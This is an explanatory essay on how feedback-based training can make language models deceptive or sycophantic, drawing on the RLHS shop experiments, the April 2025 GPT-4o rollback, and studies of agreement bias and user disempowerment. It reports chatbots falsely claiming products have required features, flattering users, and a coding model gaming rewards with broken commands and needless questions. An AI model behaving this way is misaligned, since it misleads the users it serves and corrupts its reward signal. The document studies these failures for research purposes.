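Majority voting makes a wrong answer more likely to be accepted if most evaluators would accept it. In the reading task with the general reward model, evaluators accepted 47% of wrong answers before training and 70% afterwards. If five evaluators voted independently, and every wrong answer were equally convincing, the majority would accept 44% of wrong answers before training and 84% afterwards.

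AI assistance can give annotators evidence they lack the time to find, but they may also trust the AI too much. Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker that was right 87.7% of the time overall but only 60.5% of the time on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest. On those sentences, showing people its search results and quotations raised their accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Also showing them its reasoning and verdict helped when the verdict was right but misled them when it was wrong, so there was no clear gain overall. The most accurate arrangement used the AI's verdict where its confidence was high and a majority vote of people who saw its evidence for the rest, and was right 91.3% of the time.

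The benefit disappeared with practice. People working alone were then right 82.7% of the time on the full set, and the evidence no longer improved their accuracy on the hard sentences. Showing them the full output, with verdicts and confidence, now made them less accurate. In computer code, McAleese and colleagues found that contractors working with an AI critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

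Checking facts also covers only part of what makes advice good. An assisted annotator could confirm that one in three passengers would miss the connection, but not how much the wedding matters to the traveller. Jain and colleagues also measured accuracy on a fixed set of answers. A policy trained on assisted labels would still be rewarded for errors that both the annotator and the assistant tend to miss, so those errors could become more common during training.

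## A shopping assistant trained on immediate satisfaction

Even careful annotators usually judge advice before anyone has acted on it, so they have to guess how it will turn out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a simulated shop where they could record how satisfied a customer was with a chatbot's advice and work out whether the purchase was a good one. RLHS stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, their proposed alternative to RLHF.

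### The shop and its utility rule

The customer wants a product, such as a television, and has three options. Each has a price and eight features, such as resolution and refresh rate. The chatbot's prompt lists the features but leaves some unspecified. The customer can't see the list and has to ask, and in some scenarios can't see the prices either. After the conversation, the customer buys one of the three or nothing.

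Every customer has one absolute requirement, and some also want the lowest price. True utility is

- 0 if the customer buys nothing;
- −1 if the item lacks the required feature;
- 1 if the item has the feature and the customer has no price constraint;
- the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid, if the item has the feature and price matters.

In one scenario, the customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Option A cost $1,860 and option C cost $1,438, and both had 8K. Option B cost $1,010, but its resolution was unspecified. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback said that B had 8K and recommended it, and the customer bought it. If B lacks 8K, buying C gives a utility of 1,438/1,438 = 1, buying A gives 1,438/1,860 = 0.77, and buying B gives −1. If B has 8K, buying B gives 1 and buying C still gives 1,010/1,438 = 0.70. Someone who knew that the resolution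 was unspecified should therefore have chosen B over C only if B was at least 87% likely to have 8K.

The language model Llama-3.1-70B played the customer and supplied the preference labels. It talked to the chatbots of two shops, decided what to buy from each, and then picked the shop with the more satisfactory service. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 of these labels for each of two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They trained the models either by direct preference optimisation (DPO) or by fitting a reward model and applying PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

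They collected the labels in three ways. With immediate feedback, the customer picked a shop straight after deciding what to buy. With partial hindsight, the customer first learned whether the purchased item met the requirement. With oracle hindsight, the customer had full information about the outcome, including about the items not bought.

### Satisfaction rose and utility fell

As training on immediate feedback went on, satisfaction rose steadily and true utility fell below zero. Liang and colleagues give these final results for Llama-2-7B, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1:

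| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction, DPO | True utility, DPO | Satisfaction, PPO | True utility, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Oracle hindsight | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.24 |

A satisfaction of 0.97 equals 4.9 out of 5. An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that failed their requirement, since only those purchases score below zero. On average, customers would have done better to buy nothing. PPO did significantly more harm than DPO, perhaps because it keeps generating new responses and scoring them, while DPO learns only from the responses in the data.

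Both kinds of hindsight made average utility positive. It stayed well below 1, partly because some scenarios have no suitable option and the best possible score in those is 0.

The version that Liang and colleagues published in 2026 adds restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Both have the same structure as the shop. An Italian restaurant, for example, has eight attributes, such as pasta freshness and wine list, and falls into one of three price bands. Training with hindsight again gave substantially better results than RLHF. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on something peculiar to household goods, but it could still depend on the adviser having a private list of facts, which is the case in all three settings.

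### Foresight value and hindsight value

Let s stand for the facts about the products and z for the customer's state of mind after the conversation. Let EU(s, z) be the utility the customer can expect from acting on z when the facts are s. Liang and colleagues define two ways of valuing a conversation:

foresight value = Σ b(s | z) · EU(s, z)

hindsight value = Σ P(s) · EU(s, z)

In the first, b(s | z) is what the customer believes about the products after talking to the chatbot. In the second, P(s) comes from a simulator that is not given the conversation. Foresight value is a kind of perceived utility, and differs from the result much as anticipated utility differs from experienced utility in economics.

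The chatbot's words affect foresight value by influencing both what the customer buys and what the customer expects of it. They affect hindsight value only by influencing what the customer buys. Feedback given before the outcome therefore rewards a chatbot for raising expectations, even when this leads to a worse decision.

In another of the paper's scenarios, none of the three televisions had 8K. An honest answer led the customer to buy nothing, for a utility of 0. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback said that A and C had 8K, and the customer bought A. To illustrate with an invented figure, suppose this claim left the customer 90% sure that A had 8K. The foresight value is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and by the Bradley–Terry formula, 69% of the labels favour the false claim over the honest answer.

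Now suppose a poor simulator puts the chance that A has 8K at 30%, when the true chance is zero. The hindsight value is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and the honest answer gets 60% of the labels. Any estimate below 50% would rank the two answers correctly, and the chatbot can't raise the estimate by making bolder claims, so simulated outcomes can help even when the simulator is imperfect.

The chatbot could still exploit the simulator's mistakes without influencing them. If the simulator gave every television with an unspecified resolution a 70% chance of having 8K, training would favour steering customers towards those televisions.

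Liang and colleagues also tested a weaker simulator, Llama-2-7B, which predicted the outcomes of its own advice. With PPO, true utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 when Llama-3.1-70B was the simulator and −0.71 with immediate feedback. It is unclear how difficult the simulation was, because the first version of the paper describes hindsight as ground truth supplied by the system, while a later version attributes the same scores to simulation by the 70B model. Either way, checking whether a television has 8K is much easier than predicting whether someone will catch a flight.

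Partial hindsight also allows other faults. In one scenario with hidden prices, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. A chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that only A had them, and the customer bought it, which gave a utility of 770/950 = 0.81. A customer who learns only that A meets the requirement doesn't find out that B was a cheaper match, and so has no reason to complain.

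### How much hindsight is enough

Liang and colleagues prove a theorem about how far into the future an evaluator needs to see. It has these conditions:

- The reward at each step lies between fixed limits, r_min and r_max.
- Each step's reward counts for γ times as much as the one before, where γ is below 1.
- The evaluator compares two courses of events that start from the same information, sees N steps of each, and judges the rewards in those steps correctly.
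- The evaluator chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, with sensitivity β to differences in total reward.

If R(1) and R(2) are the total rewards, the probability of preferring the first course lies in the range

σ(β · [R(1) − R(2) ± γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ)])

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the term after ± is 18 when N is 0, 2.2 when N is 20, and 0.09 when N is 50. As N grows, choices approach those of someone who could see the whole future, but slowly if the consequences take a long time to unfold. The bound covers only the error from stopping too early, not the error from a simulator that gets the outcomes wrong, so the case for imperfect simulators depends on the separation of words from outcomes and on the experiments.

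Labels given in hindsight can also mislead when the outcome depends on luck, which hardly matters in the shop because a television either has 8K or doesn't. Suppose travellers ask a chatbot whether forty minutes is enough to change planes, and it can say yes or warn them to take a later flight. Two in three who try will make the connection. Making it is worth 2 more than taking the later flight, and missing it is worth 10 less, so saying yes is worse by 2 on average. Yet in hindsight the travellers who make it prefer the yes 88% of the time, and those who miss it almost never do, so the yes wins 59% of the labels. A reward model that scores only the response would rank the yes above the warning.

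Each label here is a reasonable judgement of what happened. But a traveller can only choose one response or the other, so the labels barely reflect how bad the bad outcome was. A developer could avoid this by averaging numerical ratings of many outcomes, or by showing evaluators the whole range of outcomes at once.

### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people online to try the two chatbots, both Llama-3-8B models trained with DPO. Each person took one of ten scenarios, and half used each chatbot. They chose which questions to ask, read the chatbot's pre-generated answers, made a decision and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. The researchers measured regret by whether buyers then kept or returned the item.

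| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The differences in later satisfaction, utility and regret were all highly significant. Before people knew the outcome, they rated the two chatbots almost equally, even though one was much worse for them. Among people who used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, first ratings had no significant correlation with true utility. The covariance result therefore gives little reason to expect further training on such ratings to make those customers better off.

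This is more direct evidence about welfare than most studies of RLHF offer, but the participants were not spending their own money. The researchers told them what they needed and paid them $1.10 for about five minutes. True utility here means success at an assigned task. Someone who really wanted an 8K television might have asked more questions before buying one.

### What happened to the chatbot's claims

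*Machine Bullshit*, by largely the same group, examined the claims that the trained chatbots made. The researchers took 1,200 shop scenarios and made three versions of each, in which the cheapest option had the requested feature, lacked it, or left it unspecified. They then counted how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the feature was present:

| The feature in the chatbot's list | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
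|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three versions were equally common. When the assistant said that the cheapest option had the feature, it was right 73% of the time before training but only 39% afterwards, which is little better than the 33% expected from guessing.

The model does not seem to have lost track of the facts. The researchers estimated its beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers about the feature. Their "Bullshit Index" is 1 minus the absolute correlation between those probabilities and the model's claims, so an index near 1 means the claims are almost uncorrelated with the beliefs. The index rose by about 0.29 after RLHF, mainly because the claims changed.

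*Machine Bullshit* calls literally true statements that mislead "paltering", such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risks. In a regression on shoppers' decisions, paltering was associated with a utility loss of 0.49 before RLHF and 0.89 afterwards, when the loss was the largest of the four kinds of misleading language studied. The regression doesn't prove that paltering caused these losses, but if paltering did cause them, checking each sentence for accuracy would miss a large part of the problem.

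Another language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, produced most of the labels for misleading language. It agreed with the majority of human judges 70% to 90% of the time, but the humans agreed with one another very little. The counts of false claims about features are more reliable, because the researchers controlled what was in the list.

The effects also appeared outside the shop, but were weaker. In 2,400 scenarios covering 100 kinds of assistant, the four kinds of misleading language became 8 to 10 percentage points more common after RLHF, compared with 27 to 58 points in the shop. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, Liang and colleagues found that training on immediate feedback lowered the original model's accuracy, while training on partial hindsight raised it.

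The same pattern appeared on HaluEval, which tests whether a model can tell if a text contains invented information. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on question answering was 57% before training, 50% after RLHF and 58% after training with hindsight. On summaries, the figures were 58%, 51% and 60%. These are yes-or-no questions, so even the best of these models was not much better than guessing. Still, training affected the results even though the data consisted only of shopping conversations.

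### How closely the shop resembles ordinary training

A language model supplied every training label, so the experiment depends on whether it chose as people would. Liang and colleagues checked this on ten scenarios with 30 participants each. The majority preferred the same shop as the model in all ten, and the model's purchase decisions matched people's 95% of the time. This is encouraging, but if the majority agreed with the model in only 75% of scenarios generally, a sample of ten would still show full agreement about one time in 18. Participants in the main study also rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome, so real customers might reward false good news less strongly than the simulated customer did.

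The training was also much narrower than that of a commercial chatbot. InstructGPT's annotators also had instructions about honesty, and the model invented fewer facts after RLHF. In the shop, the labels depended only on the customer's satisfaction, and nothing else in the training favoured accuracy. The models were small and old by the standards of late 2026. A more capable model might give better advice, but it might also be better at raising expectations, and these experiments don't show which effect would be larger.

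The shop also made deception easy, because only the chatbot knew the features and a false claim had no consequences until after the customer had judged it. A developer with this problem could show annotators the list of features, just as a complete record helps an evaluator who can see only part of what an assistant did. Hindsight is more useful when the missing fact is about the future. For example, the traveller's annotator could read every timetable and still not know whether the first plane would be late.

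### Training on real outcomes

Liang and colleagues simulated outcomes because exposing people to real ones is practically and ethically difficult. Some real outcomes, however, are already on record. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes training forecasting models on past events while withholding any information from after the forecast date. Each forecast is then scored using evidence the model could not have had. A developer could use flight records in the same way to improve estimates of how often people miss a connection, although this would reward accurate forecasts rather than good advice itself.

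Other developers learn from what users do later. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its Composer model on the behaviour of real users because it says simulated users inevitably introduce errors. According to daily.dev's summary of Cursor's account, users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often after this training, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Keeping an edit is better evidence of its quality than liking it at first sight, because the user has had a chance to run the code.

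The model also learned to avoid bad marks without doing better work. It sometimes issued broken commands that avoided a negative reward, or put off an edit by asking unnecessary questions. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots in public use, describes the opposite problem, in which ratings discouraged questions. Users seldom gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but did reward the concrete answer that followed, so a model of their ratings scored long answers above clarifying questions. Delayed feedback helps only if the developer can work out which response to credit.

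*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) compared true outcomes with users' reactions over a longer period. A small model shopped for simulated customers by day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successes. When the judge used the true outcome, the model's average score rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week. One run lasted a simulated year and ended at 61. The quality of the purchases hardly changed, and most of the gain came from learning to complete a purchase at all, which the model did in 19% of test tasks at first and 99% after two weeks.

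When a second model judged success from customers' reactions, three of five runs collapsed after the first night. The judge had counted polite farewells, such as "thanks for trying", as approval. A stricter judge ignored reactions that didn't clearly show whether the result was good or bad. Four of its five runs did nearly as well as training on true outcomes for two weeks but then declined, apparently because so few reactions were clear enough to learn from.

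These shoppers knew whether they had got what they asked for, but Kongsilp also tested a customer-service task in which customers saw only the conversation, not whether the assistant had changed their booking or order. The stricter judge read their reactions correctly, yet in 80% of the attempts it accepted, the assistant had failed and the customer had thanked it.

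## The ChatGPT update withdrawn in April 2025

In the simulated shop, a chatbot trained on immediate feedback learned to win approval by giving false good news. Something similar may have happened to ChatGPT in April 2025, when about 500 million people used it each week. It became noticeably more flattering and agreeable after an update that OpenAI had trained partly on users' ratings. The company withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what went wrong.

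### From release to withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also mentions that the model endorsed harmful ideas.

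By Sunday OpenAI had realised that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Such tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some of the experts who try out each model by hand thought this one felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's release process did not include a test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, discouraged it. The company gave more weight to the users' reactions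 than to the experts' impressions and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it measured users' approval, which OpenAI had partly trained the model to earn. When OpenAI's researchers trained summarising models too far, fresh human judgements exposed the fault because annotators disliked the garbled summaries. But people who enjoy agreement would presumably keep rewarding it. User feedback did help alert OpenAI over the weekend, perhaps because people objected to the pattern once they had seen enough of it, even if they had liked single replies.

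### What OpenAI knew about the cause

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec, and whether users like it. The April update combined changes to memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user), the use of feedback and the freshness of the data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Unlike preference labels, these ratings each apply to a single response and come from the person who asked the question.

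In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It was more cautious in its second account. It knew that the update had added the ratings signal and that the resulting model was more sycophantic, but it described its view of how the two were linked as an early assessment. It thought that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the ratings had probably made matters worse because users sometimes favour agreeable responses. OpenAI had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account reports retraining the same model without the ratings signal, which would be the most direct test.

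The suspicion is plausible, because a small change in weights can change which response gets the higher combined reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal scores correcting a user's false belief 1 point above agreeing with it, while the ratings signal scores agreeing 2 points above correcting. If ratings have 20% of the weight, the combined reward is 0.4 points higher for correcting. If they have 40%, it is 0.2 points higher for agreeing. A policy that agreed 20% of the time before training would, after training at t = 5, agree 3% of the time with the first weights and 40% of the time with the second.

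OpenAI promised to block releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give hands-on testing more weight and invite some users to try models early. In its first account, OpenAI said it was revising its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", which should bring the reward closer to the utility people experience. It also planned to let users choose among several default personalities, which would respect their preferences but could let someone who likes flattery choose more of it.

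### When training increases agreement

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive a condition under which optimisation makes a policy agree more often with a user's false belief. In one example, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds that they think it can. A response either agrees with the user or corrects them.

Let p be the share of the starting policy's responses that agree. Let m(agree) be the average of exp(t · r) over those responses, and m(correct) the same average over the corrections. Then

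change in the share that agrees = p(1 − p) · [m(agree) − m(correct)] / Z(t)

where Z(t) is the sum that makes the trained policy's probabilities add up to one. Agreement becomes more common exactly when m(agree) is larger than m(correct). Under light optimisation, this comes down to whether agreeing responses have the higher average score. It is the covariance result with agreement in place of true utility.

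Suppose that all agreeing responses are alike, all corrections are alike, and 60% of annotators choose agreement. The gap in score between agreement and correction is then log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. A policy that agreed 20% of the time before training would agree 27% of the time at t = 1 and 65% at t = 5.

The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero if the starting policy almost always corrects the user. Shapira and colleagues infer that a model that is confident in its knowledge is largely unaffected. This is true only if the score gap is moderate, because strong optimisation can make even a one-in-10,000 response common if its score is high enough.

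The average score can also give the wrong answer under stronger optimisation. Suppose every correction scores 1. Nine in ten agreeing responses are clumsy and score 0, but the tenth makes the user's mistake sound insightful and scores 3. Annotators then choose the correction in 67% of comparisons between the two kinds of response, and the average score for agreement is only 0.3. If the starting policy agrees 20% of the time, training has this effect:

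| Optimisation strength t | Share of responses that agree |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 17% |
| 1 | 21% |
| 2 | 58% |
| 3 | 91% |

A developer who checked at t = 0.5 would conclude that training reduced sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues also construct a case of the opposite reversal, in which agreement increases at first, but a few very high-scoring corrections overtake it as optimisation gets stronger.

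### How bias in the labels reaches the reward

A reward model's scores for agreeing and correcting responses can differ on average only because of how people judge one against the other. Shapira and colleagues therefore measure annotators' bias by the average log odds that they prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the labels exactly, this number equals the gap in average score, so the reward model reproduces the bias in full. The bias is towards whatever the user believes, so balancing a data set between the two sides of a political debate would not remove it. Annotators could still reward agreement with users on both sides.

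The result is less reliable when no set of scores fits the labels. Shapira and colleagues give an example with two agreeing responses, a and b, and two corrections, c and d. Annotators choose b over d 98% of the time, d over c 94% of the time, and c over b 64% of the time. These preferences form a cycle of the kind Xing studied. The average log odds favour agreement by 0.32, mainly because annotators choose b over d so often, but the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores favour correction by 0.07. If a and b were the corrections, annotators would favour correction on average, but the reward model would score agreement higher.

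The reward model is certain to share a bias towards agreement if that bias exceeds

ε / [δ(1 − δ)]

Here ε is the average error in the fitted probabilities for comparisons between agreement and correction. The true and fitted probabilities for these comparisons all lie between δ and 1 − δ. With an average error of 2 percentage points and probabilities between 10% and 90%, the threshold is 0.22, which corresponds to about 56% of annotators choosing agreement in every such comparison.

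Annotators might favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter a lot, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but do not test it. If they are right, thumbs-up ratings would be a particularly risky reward, because they always come from the person who wrote the prompt.

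### How often people and reward models favour agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had already found that people and reward models sometimes prefer a sycophantic answer to a correct one. The researchers described pairs of responses from a data set published by Anthropic using 23 features, and estimated how each affected people's choices. Other things being equal, people were somewhat more likely to choose a response that matched the user's beliefs. They were also more likely to choose a truthful one.

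Agreement is often the right response, however, and a general taste for it need not be a mistake. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, separated users' claims by whether they were valid. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable response, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one:

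| User's claim | HH-RLHF (Anthropic's data) | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 10.6 | 8.6 | 1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | 14.5 | 14.2 | 4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | 3.4 | 23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak. In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, it is stronger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones. The worrying exception is Chatbot Arena, whose voters clearly preferred agreement when a user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Their preference for agreement also rose from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones, whereas in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

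Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, while the HH-RLHF crowdworkers played the part of users. This fits the conjecture about people who rate responses to their own prompts, but the data sets differ in many other ways. Community Alignment, for instance, recruited annotators in five countries to study diverse values. A language model also graded the claims and responses, although it matched the majority of human judges on 92% of 299 test items.

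Even sensible labels could produce a sycophantic reward model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if most users' claims in a data set are valid, annotators will have good reason to reward agreement, but the model may learn that agreement is good in general. This error would be in the model's fit, not the labels, and more examples of mistaken users would help correct it.

Shapira and colleagues directly tested three public reward models fitted to human comparisons. They took questions with known answers and added either a user's mistaken guess or a follow-up in which the user doubted the chatbot's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with each model. The responses that agreed had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three models, although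 the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

They then used a reward model to pick the best of N responses from a different policy. As N grew, the selected responses became more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had scored higher and less sycophantic on the rest. The reward gap therefore predicted the direction of change, and on most prompts optimisation should have made the answers more accurate. However, a version of the policy trained by reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the original across the full set of prompts.

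The 30% to 40% figure is uncertain. The researchers produced the two kinds of response by instructing the model either to support the user or to put accuracy first, and these instructions may also have changed the tone and length. They acknowledge that a reward model might simply give higher scores to an encouraging style. At least one prompt, which asked for the chatbot's favourite colour and suggested blue, contained no false belief, so agreeing with it would not mislead anyone.

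### A penalty for agreement

To stop training from increasing sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the score of any response that agrees with a false belief:

λ = (1/t) · log[m(agree) / m(correct)], or zero if this is negative

They prove that this penalty produces the policy closest in KL divergence to the ordinary trained policy among all those that agree no more often than the starting policy. In the example where 60% of annotators choose agreement, λ is 0.41, which cancels their bias.

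In the example with clumsy and insightful-sounding agreement, a penalty of 1.23 at t = 3 brings the share of agreeing responses back from 91% to 20%. But the penalty is the same for both kinds, so insightful-sounding agreement would still grow from a tenth of agreeing responses before training to more than 99% afterwards. Users would hear agreement no more often than before training, but it would be far more persuasive.

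The penalty also leaves the starting policy's sycophancy in place, and it requires a program that can detect both false beliefs and agreement. Agreement conveyed through selective framing can be hard to detect, and a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its errors. Shapira and colleagues did not test their version, but they cite earlier experiments in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward when choosing among finished responses.

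### Ratings and written principles in 2026

Developers still train on users' reactions, as Cursor does with its coding model, and they also publish principles meant to govern what models learn from those reactions. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it intends to optimise responses for users' benefit, and not for revenue or for time on its site that does them no good. Users can change the default of truthfulness only by asking explicitly, so a model should not drift towards a user's opinions because of the mood of a conversation. The Spec describes the behaviour OpenAI wants but not the details of training, so it doesn't show how much weight thumbs-up ratings have now.

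OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI's models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people where they most need its abilities. The model should consider how someone might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or more time to think, but it should not treat its guess about their eventual decision as one they have already made. This is close to the informed-preference theory of welfare, with a safeguard against paternalism. A chatbot following this guidance would warn the traveller that they might miss the connection, then let them choose.

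Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action.

Written principles can introduce their own bias when a language model uses them to judge responses. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched 3,602 values for 20 that were likely to make such a judge favour sycophancy, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with scoring instructions that either emphasised or played down these values. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher with the emphasis than without it. Values picked at random sometimes raised it and sometimes lowered it, so the danger seems to come from particular instructions rather than written principles in general.

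OpenAI's models have come to follow its Spec more closely, but this is only indirect evidence that they are less sycophantic. Guo and Wolfe (*Introducing Model Spec Evals*, 2026) tested six OpenAI models on 596 prompts covering the whole Spec as it applies to text. GPT-4o complied on 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking on 89%, and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. The difference between the last two could be chance, but the improvement over GPT-4o is too large for that. This improvement partly reflects changes OpenAI made to the Spec after training the older models. The prompts were also mostly simple, GPT-5 Thinking graded all the answers, including its own, and Guo and Wolfe do not give a separate score for sycophancy.

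OpenAI suspected in 2025 that memory contributed to the model's sycophancy, and memory now looks like a more general problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages that invited inappropriate agreement, with and without a profile of the user just before the message. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. A long analytical text with no personal content lowered it slightly, so the extra length was not the cause. A conversation that revealed a different person's character also raised the rate, which suggests that the models were not only adapting to the user. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revised Spec has a new subsection on how models should use memories and past conversations to understand what people want.

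## User ratings and disempowering conversations with Claude

OpenAI partly blamed thumbs-up ratings for its sycophantic update of April 2025, but ratings alone don't show which kinds of conversation users rate highly. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) compared users' ratings with the content of their conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to see whether people approve of conversations that could mislead them or draw them away from their own values.

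### What the researchers measured

On their definition, a person is situationally disempowered to the extent that

- their beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
- their value judgements are not authentically their own;
- their actions are at odds with their values.

The paper defines values as lasting principles that guide someone across many situations. In its example, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince this person that the forest is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. It might pressure them into putting the economy first when they care more about the forest. Or the person might know the facts and want to protect the forest, but run short of time and submit a public comment the chatbot drafted, which misstates their position.

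Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if the person needed it to see the world accurately or act on their values, so someone who relies on GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars isn't disempowered. Deferring to someone else isn't automatically disempowering either.

A transcript rarely shows what a user values or what they did afterwards. Sharma and colleagues therefore measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could disempower the user. They compare this to seeing a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and shapes their understanding of their own health. The doctor could disempower the patient, but a good doctor acts in the patient's interests. Similarly, a conversation with high disempowerment potential may still have high true utility.

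### How often it happened

The main data set contained 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filtered out those with little relevance, such as purely technical requests. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the remaining 110,233 from "none" to "severe" for each kind of potential. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these rates for severe cases:

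| Kind of potential | Severe cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 1,300 | Claude confirms that intelligence agencies are persecuting the user |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 2,100 | Claude calls the user's partner "toxic" and says the user must leave |
| Action distortion | 1 in 6,000 | Claude scripts dozens of romantic messages, which the user sends unchanged |

Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50 conversations for each kind. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, as did about 5% of those on health or on society and culture. In software development, which made up about 40% of use, the rate was below 1%. A developer who looked only at average results could easily miss this problem.

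Users usually asked for the disempowering responses, with questions such as "what should I do?" and "am I wrong?", and seldom objected to them. When Claude distorted reality, it did so mostly by endorsing what the user already believed, and rarely by making things up. Anthropic concludes that reducing sycophancy is necessary but won't be enough, because people also voluntarily defer to Claude's judgement.

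These rates are rough estimates. When the researchers compared Opus 4.5's grades with a person's for 50 conversations, the grades matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. But Opus marked only about 1,140 conversations, or 1% of those it graded, as severe reality distortion. If it wrongly marked 1 in 100 harmless conversations as severe, those errors could account for all the severe cases, and a check on 50 conversations can't rule this out. The first filter also made errors in the other direction. In a separate test, it discarded about 12% of the conversations in which Opus found moderate or severe potential.

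### Which conversations users liked

The researchers studied approval using 563,612 interactions that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Of these ratings, 79.8% were thumbs-up. The thumbs-up rate was higher than this for conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, across all three kinds of disempowerment.

The subject of the conversation doesn't seem to explain the difference in ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* reports that the ratio of positive to negative ratings varies a lot between tasks such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model that predicts ratings can score well just by identifying the task. But Sharma and colleagues found consistent patterns across all subjects.

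Timing could explain some of the higher approval of conversations with disempowerment potential. The share of thumbs-up ratings rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, and these conversations became more common over the same period, for reasons the researchers could not identify. Because the comparison pools all the months, their approval could exceed the baseline even if users in each month rated them like any others. If they were twice as common from May 2025 onwards as before, this effect alone would put their approval about 1 percentage point above the baseline.

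Users also chose whether to rate a conversation. They may be more likely to do so when it went very well or very badly, and those who see Claude as a trusted mentor may tend to give a thumbs-up regardless of the response.

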